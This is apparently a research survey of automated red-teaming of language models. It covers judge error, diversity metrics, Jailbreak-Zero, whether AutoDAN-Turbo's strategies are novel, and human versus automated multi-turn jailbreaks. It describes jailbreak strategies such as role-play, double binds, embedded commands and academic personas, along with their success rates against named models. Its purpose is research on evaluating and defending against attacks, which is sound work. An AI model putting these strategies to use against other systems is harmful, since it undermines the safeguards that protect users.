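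Researchers often understate how much such errors distort their results. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates from 300 human-labelled conversations that its judge has about 12% false positives and 15% false negatives, and that the resulting error in the success rate is about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. At a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would be about 16%.

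The same judge can make opposite errors in different tests. Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks in tests by Chao and colleagues, but it marked many harmless answers as unsafe in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations. People aren't a perfect standard either, since they can disagree about what counts as harm, and better judges can't fully remove that disagreement. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators agreed on only 76% of 288 replies, less often than either agreed with the automated judge.

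### Four ways to measure diversity

The simplest measures of diversity compare wording. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with others from the same attacker. Many researchers instead average the distance between the embeddings of every pair of prompts, which reflects differences in meaning. Both methods take little compute and need no list of known strategies, but Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, warn that prompts can be far apart without being different attacks.

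An attacker sends four messages to the chatbot guarding the password "marigold". They ask it to play a pirate reading a map aloud, an astronaut calling mission control, a chef naming an ingredient and a clerk reading evidence in court, and each character is supposed to say the password. The messages share few words and have unrelated subjects, so they would score well on wording and on distance. But they all use role-play, and a chatbot that learned to keep secrets while in character would resist all four. A fifth message that returned to the pirate but asked for the password in code would look almost like a copy of the first, even though it added a second strategy.

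Another approach sorts the prompts into clusters and counts the clusters. The count is easier to interpret than an average distance, but clusters built from embeddings can also reflect subject rather than strategy. Such a method would probably put the pirate, astronaut, chef and clerk prompts in four separate clusters. Labelling each prompt by strategy first avoids this problem if the labels are right.

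Coverage measures use categories fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues made a grid of 154 combinations, from 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles, and measured the share that an attacker had filled. A single prompt fills a combination even if it works badly, so they also added up the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each. A fixed list can't reveal new attack styles, because the judge has to assign every prompt to a style already on it.

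Coverage does not measure how evenly an attacker's successes are spread across categories. If there are four categories and 97 of 100 successes fall into one, with one success in each of the others, the attacker has still covered all four. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system that looks for prompt injections, therefore uses two measures of balance. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories, which is only 0.06 in this example. Normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for a single category to 1 for an even spread, is 0.12. The two scores can also diverge. An attacker whose successes are spread evenly over four of 14 categories scores 0.75 on the Gini-Simpson index but only 0.53 on normalised entropy, because the ten empty categories lower entropy more.

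Diversity measures are more useful when they cover only successful attacks, since an attacker can easily produce varied prompts that don't work. *ASPIRE* counts only confirmed vulnerabilities, and *PersonaTeaming* (2025) averages distances only among successful prompts. *X-Teaming* (2025) also measures how much the attacker's plans differ, which shows how many approaches the attacker considered but not how many worked.

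### Diversity loss during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied an attacker that training rewarded only for success. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests after every round of training. Tava measured the average distance between the attacks on each request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average, so a value of 1 meant no loss of diversity.

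By the end of three separate runs, diversity had fallen by 37% to 39%, to values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Someone who looked only at success would have seen steady improvement. Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the loss look more certain than it is.

Part of the loss came from longer prompts, because embeddings of long texts tend to lie closer together. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss shrank to 28–32%.

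Distance also failed to reflect a large difference in strategy between two of the runs. By this measure, they had lost almost the same amount of diversity at the last checkpoint. But hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks in one run and only 32% in the other, where three other strategies had substantial shares. A program assigned these labels and no person checked them, but they suggest that equal distances can correspond to very different degrees of mode collapse. A search for near-copies wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since it flagged at most 21% of prompts in any run and can miss paraphrases of one template.

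### Jailbreak-Zero

Most attackers begin with a fixed list of harmful requests. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the list with 14 safety policies, each describing a class of harm. The attacker may ask for anything that would break one of these policies. Hu and colleagues argue that developers can train a model to refuse the requests on a fixed list without making it safer in general.

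In its basic form, Jailbreak-Zero has an attacker model write 20,000 prompts for each policy without seeing any of the target's replies. The attacker receives the policy and a general instruction to think of ways around the target's safeguards, with no named strategies or worked examples. The target answers each prompt five times, and the prompt succeeds only if the judge finds all five answers unsafe. This rule reduces the chance that a single judge error will count as a success.

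Hu and colleagues then score the attacker on three qualities besides its success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, after the removal of near-copies.
- Diversity is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy, which a program finds by clustering embeddings.
- Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, judged by how predictable they are to a small model trained on real conversations.

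The attacker was also trained on its own successes and failures. To increase diversity, similar prompts were removed from the training examples, and to increase fidelity, the attacker was trained to favor successful prompts that sounded like real users. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
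| Untrained, told to change topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone slightly reduced the number of topics, as Tava's results would suggest. Removing similar examples nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered success by less than 4 points. The comparison with the untrained attacker is less certain because when a policy had fewer than 1,000 successful prompts, Hu and colleagues counted topics only among the prompts it had, and a smaller sample will usually contain fewer topics.

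The number of topics also depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a cluster. The diversity-trained attacker covered more topics than the success-trained one at every similarity threshold that Hu and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts. But the counts measure variety in topics, not strategies, so an attacker could get an excellent score by using the same fictional framing for 300 subjects.

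Hu and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-Zero on fixed requests. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, the untrained attacker wrote 1,000 prompts, tested them on two open models and sent the best 30 to the real target. They report success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these two targets, the judge model that decided whether an attack had succeeded was different from the one used to select prompts, which gives some protection against counting prompts that only fooled the first judge.

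With the same number of calls to the attacker model, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 28% for PAIR. On GPT-4o, the rates were 98%, 91% and 56.5%. The count excludes calls to the two open models that screened the prompts, so the comparison wasn't fully equal, but it still shows that writing many prompts and choosing among them can beat refining a few.

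Leaving out expert-written strategies made almost no difference. When Hu and colleagues gave the same attacker PAIR's instructions, its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 96.5% instead of 96.0%. Replacing the attacker with the older Vicuna-13B cut the rate to 30.5%. A capable attacker had evidently already learned enough about jailbreaks not to need advice, which fits the suspicion that attackers learn people's strategies from training data. Jailbreak-Zero did much worse on GPT-5, with success rates of 14% and 23% at the two lowest reasoning settings and zero at medium. At medium, the service rejected most prompts with an error message before the model replied, so a filter probably caused the zero.

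### What a fair comparison of people and machines must hold equal

When human and automated attackers are compared, both should attack the same version of the target, with the same filters and settings, and receive the same feedback. A person who sees only a refusal is at a disadvantage against a program that also gets a score from 1 to 10. The rules should also state whether people may use language models, since a person with a good attacker model is no longer a purely human competitor.

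Time is harder to equalise because a program can send thousands of messages while a person thinks about one. A study can give both sides the same number of hours, or the same amount of money for wages and computing, and the choice may change which side wins. A study should also report each side's preparation, since a program may have built a strategy library before the test and an expert may have years of practice.

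When a study compares human and automated attackers, both sides need the same number of queries, per goal and in total. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that many people, usually fewer than 500, tried each task in its human contest, while the automated attack had a single run of up to 800 queries. Counting a task as solved if anyone solved it gives the human side hundreds of fresh starts. The program should get as many restarts, or the study should compare it with individual people. Average attempts per person can also mislead. In the logs that Mulla and colleagues studied, the median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698.

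Organisers should assign the same goals to human and automated attackers. If people can skip a hard goal while a program must attempt every one, their success rates cover different tasks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people also put more effort into some tasks than others, while the program did not.

The same judge should score every reply with the source of the prompt hidden, and it shouldn't be the judge that guided the search. People should check a sample of its scores for both human-written and machine-written prompts, because it may make more mistakes on replies to the machine-written ones. To compare diversity, the study should draw equal numbers of successful attacks from people and programs before counting strategies. Otherwise a program with 1,000 successes will probably appear more varied than a person with 20, even if it found fewer strategies per success.

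## Evidence on whether the discovered strategies are new

An attacker can have a high success rate and a good diversity score while using only strategies that people published years ago, so neither measure shows that it has discovered anything. Researchers still often describe the output of these systems as novel. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker trained to discover novel strategies, but its training begins with ideas that GPT-4o extracted from a large collection of jailbreak papers. The system in *ASTRA* (2025) sorts its stored strategies into effective, promising and ineffective ones, then instructs a language model to write a novel prompt based on them. Whether the output counts as novel depends on what it is supposed to differ from.

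### Five meanings of "new"

| What "new" means | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Absent from the system's instructions and starting library | Read both, delete anything related, and see whether the strategy still appears |
| Absent from published human catalogues | Have people match the prompts against earlier catalogues without knowing who wrote them |
| Absent from the attacker model's training data | Search the data, or use an attacker whose training data ended before anyone published the strategy |
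| A new combination of known parts | Search for earlier attacks that joined the parts, and show that the combination beats each part alone with equal attempts |
| A new kind of weakness in the target | Train a target to resist known strategies and their combinations, and show that the attack still works |

Worked examples also count as instructions, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that many automated systems include them in their instructions. It also notes that systems built from several models may give each model different instructions. A strategy missing from the attacker model's own instructions can therefore still reach that model through another one.

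Catalogues differ in how finely they divide strategies. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting jailbreaks, sorts persuasion into a few broad groups, one of which covers both urgency and scarcity. Under that scheme, a prompt about a deadline and one about the last remaining copy use the same strategy, while a finer catalogue would list them separately. Researchers should choose the level of detail before seeing an attack, because choosing it afterwards can make the attack look old or new.

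Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but they can compare its cut-off date with the date a strategy was first published. If a strategy was first published in March 2025, and an attacker trained only on text from before 2025 finds it without help, the attacker has discovered it, even though people know it too. Wallace and colleagues make a related claim, that GPT-Red independently rediscovered a known attack.

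A combination of strategies needs its own test because one of them may add nothing. For example, an attacker might ask the chatbot that guards the password "marigold" to play a pirate and give the password in code. If the request for code works just as well without the role-play, the attack isn't really a combination.

The most demanding standard for novelty is that a strategy exploits a new kind of weakness, because attacks that look nothing alike may exploit the same flaw. Research on the internals of language models suggests that many different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same internal signal that a request is harmful. A strategy that no person has described before could be another way of suppressing that signal.

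### The human catalogue

The catalogue most relevant to AutoDAN-Turbo comes from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It lists 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, drawn from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. Some are honest, such as citing evidence or an expert, and others are dishonest, such as threats and false promises. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example of someone trying to persuade a smoker to quit. The example for logical appeal lists the harms of smoking and the benefits of stopping.

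The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a named technique. This attack, PAP, succeeded on more than 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten trials.

None of the 40 techniques in Zeng and colleagues' paper was new as a form of persuasion. The sources for logical appeal go back to 1964, and a Reddit user had jailbroken a chatbot with an emotional appeal before the paper appeared. The paper's contribution was to apply the social science of persuasion systematically to language models.

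The catalogue leaves out role-play and imaginary settings, which Zeng and colleagues treat as separate kinds of attack. Three experts checked 240 of the rewritten prompts and found that 10% assigned the model a persona and 8% set up an imaginary world. Some overlap is natural, since misrepresenting oneself is already a form of role-play.

### AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies beside the catalogue

The instructions for AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser contain the same 40 technique names as Zeng and colleagues' catalogue. The only other label the instructions supply is for a plain request with no persuasion. Liu and colleagues nonetheless claim that AutoDAN-Turbo discovers strategies "from scratch", without "predefined scopes".

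Liu and colleagues list 15 strategies from the library built with Gemma-7B as the attacker, which held 73 strategies in their main experiments. None of the 15 shares a name with an entry in the catalogue, but most of their definitions describe an entry in it.

| Strategy found by AutoDAN-Turbo | Nearest techniques in the human catalogue |
|---|---|
| Inferred Expectations | Injunctive norm (appealing to what one is supposed to do) |
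| Competitive Fear-Driven Persuasion | Threats, negative emotional appeal |
| Competitive Compliance and Dilemma Contrast | Social proof (pointing to what others do), threats |
| Counteractive Narrative Appeal for LLM | Storytelling |
| Extended Analysis under Assumed Time Constraints | Time pressure |
| Urgency-Induced Complexity | Time pressure |
| Incentivized Scenario Illustration | Compensation, false promises |
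| Coercive Dissuasion | Social punishment, threats |
| Distress Exploitation Through Distortion | False information, negative emotional appeal |
| Prospective Imaginative Engagement | Loosely, storytelling or priming |
| Methodical Doubt and Exclusion | Loosely, logical appeal |
| Scenario-Based Role Pacing | None |
| Double Bind | None |
| Embedded Hypnotic Commands | None |
| Complex Suggestion Embedding | None |

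Nine of the 15 discovered strategies have a close counterpart, and two have a loose one. Another reader might classify a few differently, but the overlap is too large to be a coincidence.

The four strategies without a counterpart aren't new to people either. Scenario-Based Role Pacing is a form of role-play, the strategy behind DAN. A double bind offers two choices that both lead to the desired result, as when someone asks the marigold chatbot whether it would rather spell the password or sing it. In its definitions, AutoDAN-Turbo describes the double bind as a social engineering technique and traces Embedded Hypnotic Commands to conversational hypnosis. Complex Suggestion Embedding is much the same as Embedded Hypnotic Commands, but in more elaborate language.

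These last three are still the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim. The system's instructions did not name them, and Zeng and colleagues had not listed them. However, their definitions show that two of them were existing human techniques. The language model evidently drew these from its training data and applied them to a new purpose, much as Zeng and colleagues had done with social science.

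Other entries that Liu and colleagues print are more familiar. The paper's opening example combines two separate catalogue entries, expert testimony and the experience of ordinary users. In a log meant to show how the system explores a new strategy, the program retrieves false promises, which has the same name in the catalogue, and later retrieves role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Even the attacker's first prompt in that log, written before the program had retrieved anything, casts the target as a scientist doing a theoretical exercise.

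AutoDAN-Turbo's high success rate isn't evidence that its strategies are new. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of PAP averaged an 11.1% success rate across the eight main targets, about a fifth of AutoDAN-Turbo's, though the two use many of the same techniques. The difference presumably comes from how AutoDAN-Turbo applies them.

### How a summariser's labels can mislead

The summariser may use a catalogue name whenever one seems to fit, so its labels can hide a new idea. If an attacker found an unusual way to exploit a deadline, the summariser might well label it "time pressure". The library would keep the prompt as an example, but anyone who read only the names and definitions would miss what was different about it.

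The same instructions can also make an old idea look new. They call for a formal definition and allow a combined description when a prompt mixes several strategies. The summariser reuses an existing entry only if it judges the strategy to be the same, so a small difference is enough for another entry with an impressive name. For example, Urgency-Induced Complexity is time pressure in elaborate language, and two of the 15 printed strategies rely on competition with other AI assistants. The library may therefore have considerably more entries than distinct ideas.

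Some labels don't match their examples. Counteractive Narrative Appeal is defined as rebutting discriminatory remarks, but its example is a story unrelated to discrimination. Prospective Imaginative Engagement is defined as asking the target to picture a future success, but its example refers to an invented earlier conversation. Comparing only names and definitions would misclassify both, which is also a reason for caution about the table above.

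Liu and colleagues checked the summariser against five people, but this doesn't show whether the strategies are new. The people could choose only one of four descriptions written by the summariser, or "other", so their agreement with it shows only that its label fitted the prompt better than its other labels did. In a test of novelty, experts would group the unlabelled prompts by strategy after they had been mixed with jailbreaks written by people. Any group that contained only machine-written prompts would be worth examining as a possible new strategy.

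### Whether later attacks reuse earlier skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) examines 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. Its hypothesis is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones.

An automated process extracts the skills from these attacks and compresses them into a smaller set of basic ones, called primitives. It uses sparse dictionary learning, which represents each item as a list of numbers *v* and looks for a set of building blocks *d*₁, *d*₂, … such that:

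*v* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

"Sparse" means that most of the weights *a* are zero, so each item is made of only a few blocks. A language model then writes a readable description of each block. If a few blocks learned from earlier attacks can closely reproduce a later attack, that attack probably contains little new.

The study finds that small combinations of earlier skills explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improve as the dictionary covers more skills. Some improvement is likely for any kind of attack, because a larger set of skills can approximate almost anything better. The result is therefore convincing only if the dictionary explains new attacks better than it explains unrelated text.

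The researchers also trained models on varied combinations of the primitives, which made the models substantially more robust to attacks that were not in the training data, including multi-turn attacks. If those attacks had relied mainly on new skills, this training should have helped much less.

The method has the same weakness as AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser. A language model describes the skills, and it may describe an unfamiliar skill in familiar words before the comparison begins. A good average fit can also hide a small but important new idea, because the most original part of an attack is the part that the old building blocks fail to reproduce. Because the corpus is limited to published papers, the study can't show whether an attack that looks new in the literature had already appeared on a forum.

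Human researchers devised many of the published attacks themselves, so if later attacks mostly reuse earlier skills, people recombine known ideas too.

### Systems that recombine by design

Some systems are designed to recombine existing strategies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AutoDAN-Turbo, argue in *STAR* that attackers working directly with text tend to write prompts with similar meanings. Their system works with a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It extracts the principal components of existing strategies, recombines them into new strategies, and turns these into prompts.

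Principal components are the directions in which a set of items differs most. In the usual form of the technique, *μ* is the average of the known strategies, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the components, and a new strategy has the form:

*s* = *μ* + *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + …

Suppose the known strategies differ mainly in how much authority they claim and how fictional their setting is. The system could then choose large values for both, even if no known strategy had combined them. A quality in which the known strategies didn't differ, such as the language of the request, could only come from the step that turns the numbers back into words. *STAR* reports higher success and more diverse strategies than the best earlier methods, which is consistent with a more thorough search through combinations of existing qualities.

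*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system that searches over combinations of existing text samples. It uses reinforcement learning to choose which samples to combine into the attacker's instructions, aiming for attacks that are both successful and diverse. Each trial is slow and costly, so the system can test only a small share of the possible combinations and must balance reusing those that have worked against trying others.

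Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques alone can form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. People have tried only some of these, so a program can easily find a combination that nobody has used before, though many such combinations will be pointless.

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) describes a system that combines basic strategies for text and images. A planner chooses which to use from a list that people drew up. Against GPT-5, the planner chose some strategies often and others never, and those it chose often generally had higher success rates.

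### An attacker that learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning might be more likely to produce strategies that differ from human ideas, because it rewards whatever works. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with reinforcement learning and examined the strategies the attackers had learned.

Training an attacker against a well-protected target is difficult because the target refuses nearly everything at first. Refused attempts all score zero, so the scores don't show which prompts came closest to succeeding. Burzyński and colleagues therefore start with a modified version of the target that rarely refuses. When the attacker's average score passes a threshold, training moves to a version that refuses more often, and eventually to the original model. The default curriculum has six versions, including the original.

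The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B as the attacker and tested it on requests for dangerous chemicals, explosives and illegal drugs. For each target model in the main experiment, they selected four requests on which an attacker without this training had failed in thousands of attempts. After training, an average of 26% to 61% of single prompts succeeded against gpt-oss-120b, depending on the request, and from below 1% to 50% succeeded against Gemma 4 31B. Attackers trained directly on the original targets succeeded on only one of the eight requests.

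The attackers clearly learned something useful from training, but their strategies were familiar. The researchers examined prompts written for the version of Gemma that reasons before it answers. Many gave the target an authoritative role, such as scientist, professor or tutor, and presented the request as teaching, coursework or research. Separately trained attackers arrived at similar strategies. In one run that the researchers followed from start to finish, the prompts shifted from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones.

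Burzyński and colleagues do not claim to have discovered these strategies. They note that the roles resemble persona attacks from earlier research and the role-play prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from the web.

It is tempting to treat the agreement between runs as independent rediscovery. But every run started from the same attacker model, with the same training data, so all of them could have drawn on the same human examples. The training method also discourages attackers from moving far from where they started. It maximises a quantity of roughly this form:

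average judge score − *β* × (distance from the original attacker model)

The distance measures how much the attacker's choice of words has changed, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. In a separate test on another request, the researchers tried several values with three runs each. At *β* = 2, two of the three runs failed before reaching the original target. Without a penalty, the attackers still succeeded, but two of the three ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time. A moderate penalty keeps the prompts varied but favours strategies that the original model was already likely to use.

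Some of the agreement may also come from the target model. Developers want models to help scientists and teachers, so an academic request may be a weak point that any capable attacker would find. Repeating the experiment with attackers from different model families would help separate the two explanations. Counting how often each strategy appears would also help, since the researchers only inspected examples.

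The attackers learned strategies that generalised to new requests, even if people had used those strategies before. In another experiment, Burzyński and colleagues trained each attacker on eight requests at once and tested it on 39 others. Single prompts succeeded 44% of the time against Gemma and 54% against gpt-oss. An earlier training method did better, at 60% and 63%.

### What recombination can still achieve

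A defender may care little whether a strategy builds on earlier ones. If a filter recognises two known attacks but misses their combination, the combination is new in the way that matters to the filter's users. The attacker in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* learned from published papers that the developers of the defences it faced could also have read. After one round of training, it still succeeded on 73% of requests to a model hardened against jailbreaks, and the same attacks succeeded on 57% of requests to a second hardened model.

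It would also be unfair to judge machine-discovered strategies by a stricter standard of novelty than human ones. DAN is based on the ordinary idea of playing a character, and Zeng and colleagues adapted techniques that salespeople and campaigners had used for decades. If a researcher would get credit for a new jailbreak for being the first to apply double binds to chatbots, AutoDAN-Turbo should get some credit for doing the same.

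A defence that removes a prompt's framing may work whether or not the framing is new. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to reduce each prompt to its underlying question before it reached the target model. The training data contained 50 persuasive prompts and 50 harmless instructions, but none of the human-written jailbreak templates that circulate online. The researchers then combined 77 of those templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting 3,850 prompts to Claude 2. Without the defence, 376 succeeded, and with it, none did.

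This result suggests that persuasion and the older templates exploit the same weakness, because a defence built for one stopped the other. However, the defence lowered Claude 2's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness from 8.10 to 6.03 out of 10, presumably because the summaries also removed context that the model needed.

### Which claims survive

The evidence supports the claim that AutoDAN-Turbo builds a useful library without starting from any stored attacks. It also supports a modest claim of discovery, since the system found and used a few strategies that were in neither its instructions nor Zeng and colleagues' catalogue. It does not support the stronger claim that the system works without predefined scopes, because its designers gave the summariser a complete human catalogue and told the attacker to look for methods of persuasion.

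Claims of new combinations are the most credible. STAR and Adaptive Instruction Composition are built to produce them, and even a simple program can reach combinations that people have not tried. Claims of novelty are more doubtful when a result closely resembles something the system started with, as JailbreakSkill's document-completion strategy does. Access to earlier work also matters for attack algorithms, since Claudini's agents did much worse with only one published method.

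None of these studies establishes that an attacker found a strategy absent from its training data. None compared the strategies with text the attacker model could have been trained on, and the familiar definitions in AutoDAN-Turbo's library suggest that this text included a good deal of relevant material. The studies also don't show that any attack exploits a new kind of weakness. An attack that works on today's models may only combine older skills in a new way. To establish a new kind of weakness, researchers would have to show that the attack also defeats a model trained on many combinations of older skills.

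## Comparisons with human attackers in public contests and datasets

An automated attacker that only recombines known strategies could still outperform people, because success also depends on persistence and on choosing the right strategy for each target. Few researchers have given people and programs the same tasks. The public evidence comes mainly from a 2024 dataset of human jailbreaks, the logs of a website that hosts hacking puzzles, and a prize contest whose organisers also ran an automated attacker. People did better in the dataset and the contest, and automated attacks did better in the logs, but each time the winning side also had some other advantage.

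### Scale AI's human jailbreaks

In 2024 most automated attackers still wrote single prompts. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues instead asked experienced red teamers to hold conversations with the target. The red teamers worked for the data company Scale AI, and most had tested at least three frontier models before release. They attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Each defence altered the model itself, and no separate filter screened the messages.

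For each of 240 HarmBench requests, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes to obtain a harmful answer through a chat window. If the attempt failed or a reviewer rejected it, another red teamer could start over, with up to three people per request. A jailbreak counted only if the red teamer, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on the same requests.

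| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. LAT fits this description well, but people only just passed 50% against RR, and DERTA had not stopped the automated attacks. Cygnet's 0% success rates for automated attacks come from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues say these shouldn't be compared directly with the human results. Still, Cygnet had looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but was weaker against people, so a defence's performance against automated attacks may not predict its performance against people.

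Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. After removing sensitive material, Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. The red teamers labelled each success with one main tactic. For about a third, that tactic was a direct request, in which the person simply asks for the harmful content.

The red teamers also attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They recovered answers to 51% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 26% for the six automated attacks combined. But they had no time limit here and spent 240 hours in total, more than five per question.

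### How much the conversation helped

The human attackers could build up to a request over several messages, while every automated attack had to succeed with one. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message. The human attackers could also adjust how random the model's replies were. Two of the automated attacks had a different advantage, access to the model's weights. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several messages, because it had no public code at the time. They also didn't test people limited to one message, which would have shown how much of the gap came from using several.

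Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. They also note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks.

Spreading an attack over several messages doesn't always help much. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared attacks written as one prompt with the same attacks written as a conversation. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but the difference varied widely between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as single prompts.

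Conversation seems to help more when the attacker can adapt to the target's replies. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that does this and reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. Some of that increase comes from having more chances to succeed.

### Automated attackers that hold conversations

*X-Teaming* gave automated attackers the same freedom as Scale AI's red teamers. A planner writes several plans for each request. Each plan has a character, a setting and a sequence of topics that leads from harmless questions to the real goal. An attacker model carries out a plan over up to seven turns, adapting its messages to the replies. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 5, and when the score drops, another model rewrites the attacker's last message.

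This system succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, compared with 39% for PAIR, and on 98.1% to DeepSeek-V3. Its success rate was lower on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 67.9%, even though it was allowed more plans and turns. With the same higher limits, it reached 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a smaller test on one hardened model, success rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so the final drop amounts to two requests and may be chance.

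X-Teaming also produced more varied attacks than ActorAttack, the strongest earlier multi-turn attacker with open code. The average distance between its plans was 0.70, compared with 0.28 for ActorAttack, and its messages also differed more. *X-Teaming* criticises earlier systems for lacking the strategic diversity of human red teamers, but it compared diversity only with another program, so these scores don't show whether its attacks are as varied as people's.

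For these results, X-Teaming could send a target about 350 messages per request, using ten plans, seven turns and up to four rewrites of each message. The larger version could send about 3,000. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with roughly the attacks' original settings and judges, then under common limits of ten messages per request and no fresh starts, with three judges who had to agree on a success.

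| Attack | GPT-4o: original / common limits | GPT-5: original / common limits |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 87.9% / 59.8% | 56.6% / 25.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% / 67.3% | 24.1% / 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% / 44.7% | 81.1% / 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% / 17.6% | 71.1% / 7.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% / 19.5% | 35.2% / 10.7% |

Most of the apparent success of Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door came from lenient judges. X-Teaming's success fell about as much from the smaller budget as from the stricter judging. Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy of gradual escalation, had the smallest drop and outperformed X-Teaming on GPT-4o.

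Zhang and colleagues then tested whether X-Teaming needs its varied plans. They repeatedly ran Crescendo's method of writing messages, with enough randomness that each conversation differed, and compared it with X-Teaming's list of distinct plans. Crescendo succeeded sooner, but the two ended with similar success rates. Repeating one good strategy can therefore find about as many jailbreaks as trying many different ones, at least on this set of requests.

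X-Teaming was not tested against the four defences that Scale AI's red teamers attacked, but another automated attacker was tested against a defence similar to one of them. That defence was circuit breakers, and RR is a form of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against circuit breakers, while human red teamers had a 52% success rate against RR. The automated attacker had many more attempts, and its score drew on the target's internal probabilities, which chat users cannot see. Even so, its success suggests that much of the human lead in 2024 came from the weakness of automated attacks at the time.

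### Logs from a hacking site

Mulla and colleagues found that automated attacks outperformed manual ones in the logs of Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode where users try to make protected chatbots reveal secrets or break other rules. The data covers 1,674 users and 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or connect a program, and the site supplied sample code for connecting one.

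Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand. Automation was rare, occurring in 347 of roughly 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge. The paper gives the rate as 5.2%, which it describes as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another. The figure fits the user-challenge pairings better than either.

Users chose their own method. Someone who can write an attack script is probably more skilled and committed than the average visitor, and might also have solved more challenges by hand. The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and language models to sort the rest. A visitor who typed three messages and left therefore counted as a manual failure. Many people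 probably did something like this, since 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Another selection effect lowers automation's measured success rate, because people tend to automate the hard challenges. They have little reason to write a script for one they can solve in five minutes. Comparing the methods within each challenge removes some of this effect, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. On many of them, though, only a few users had used automation.

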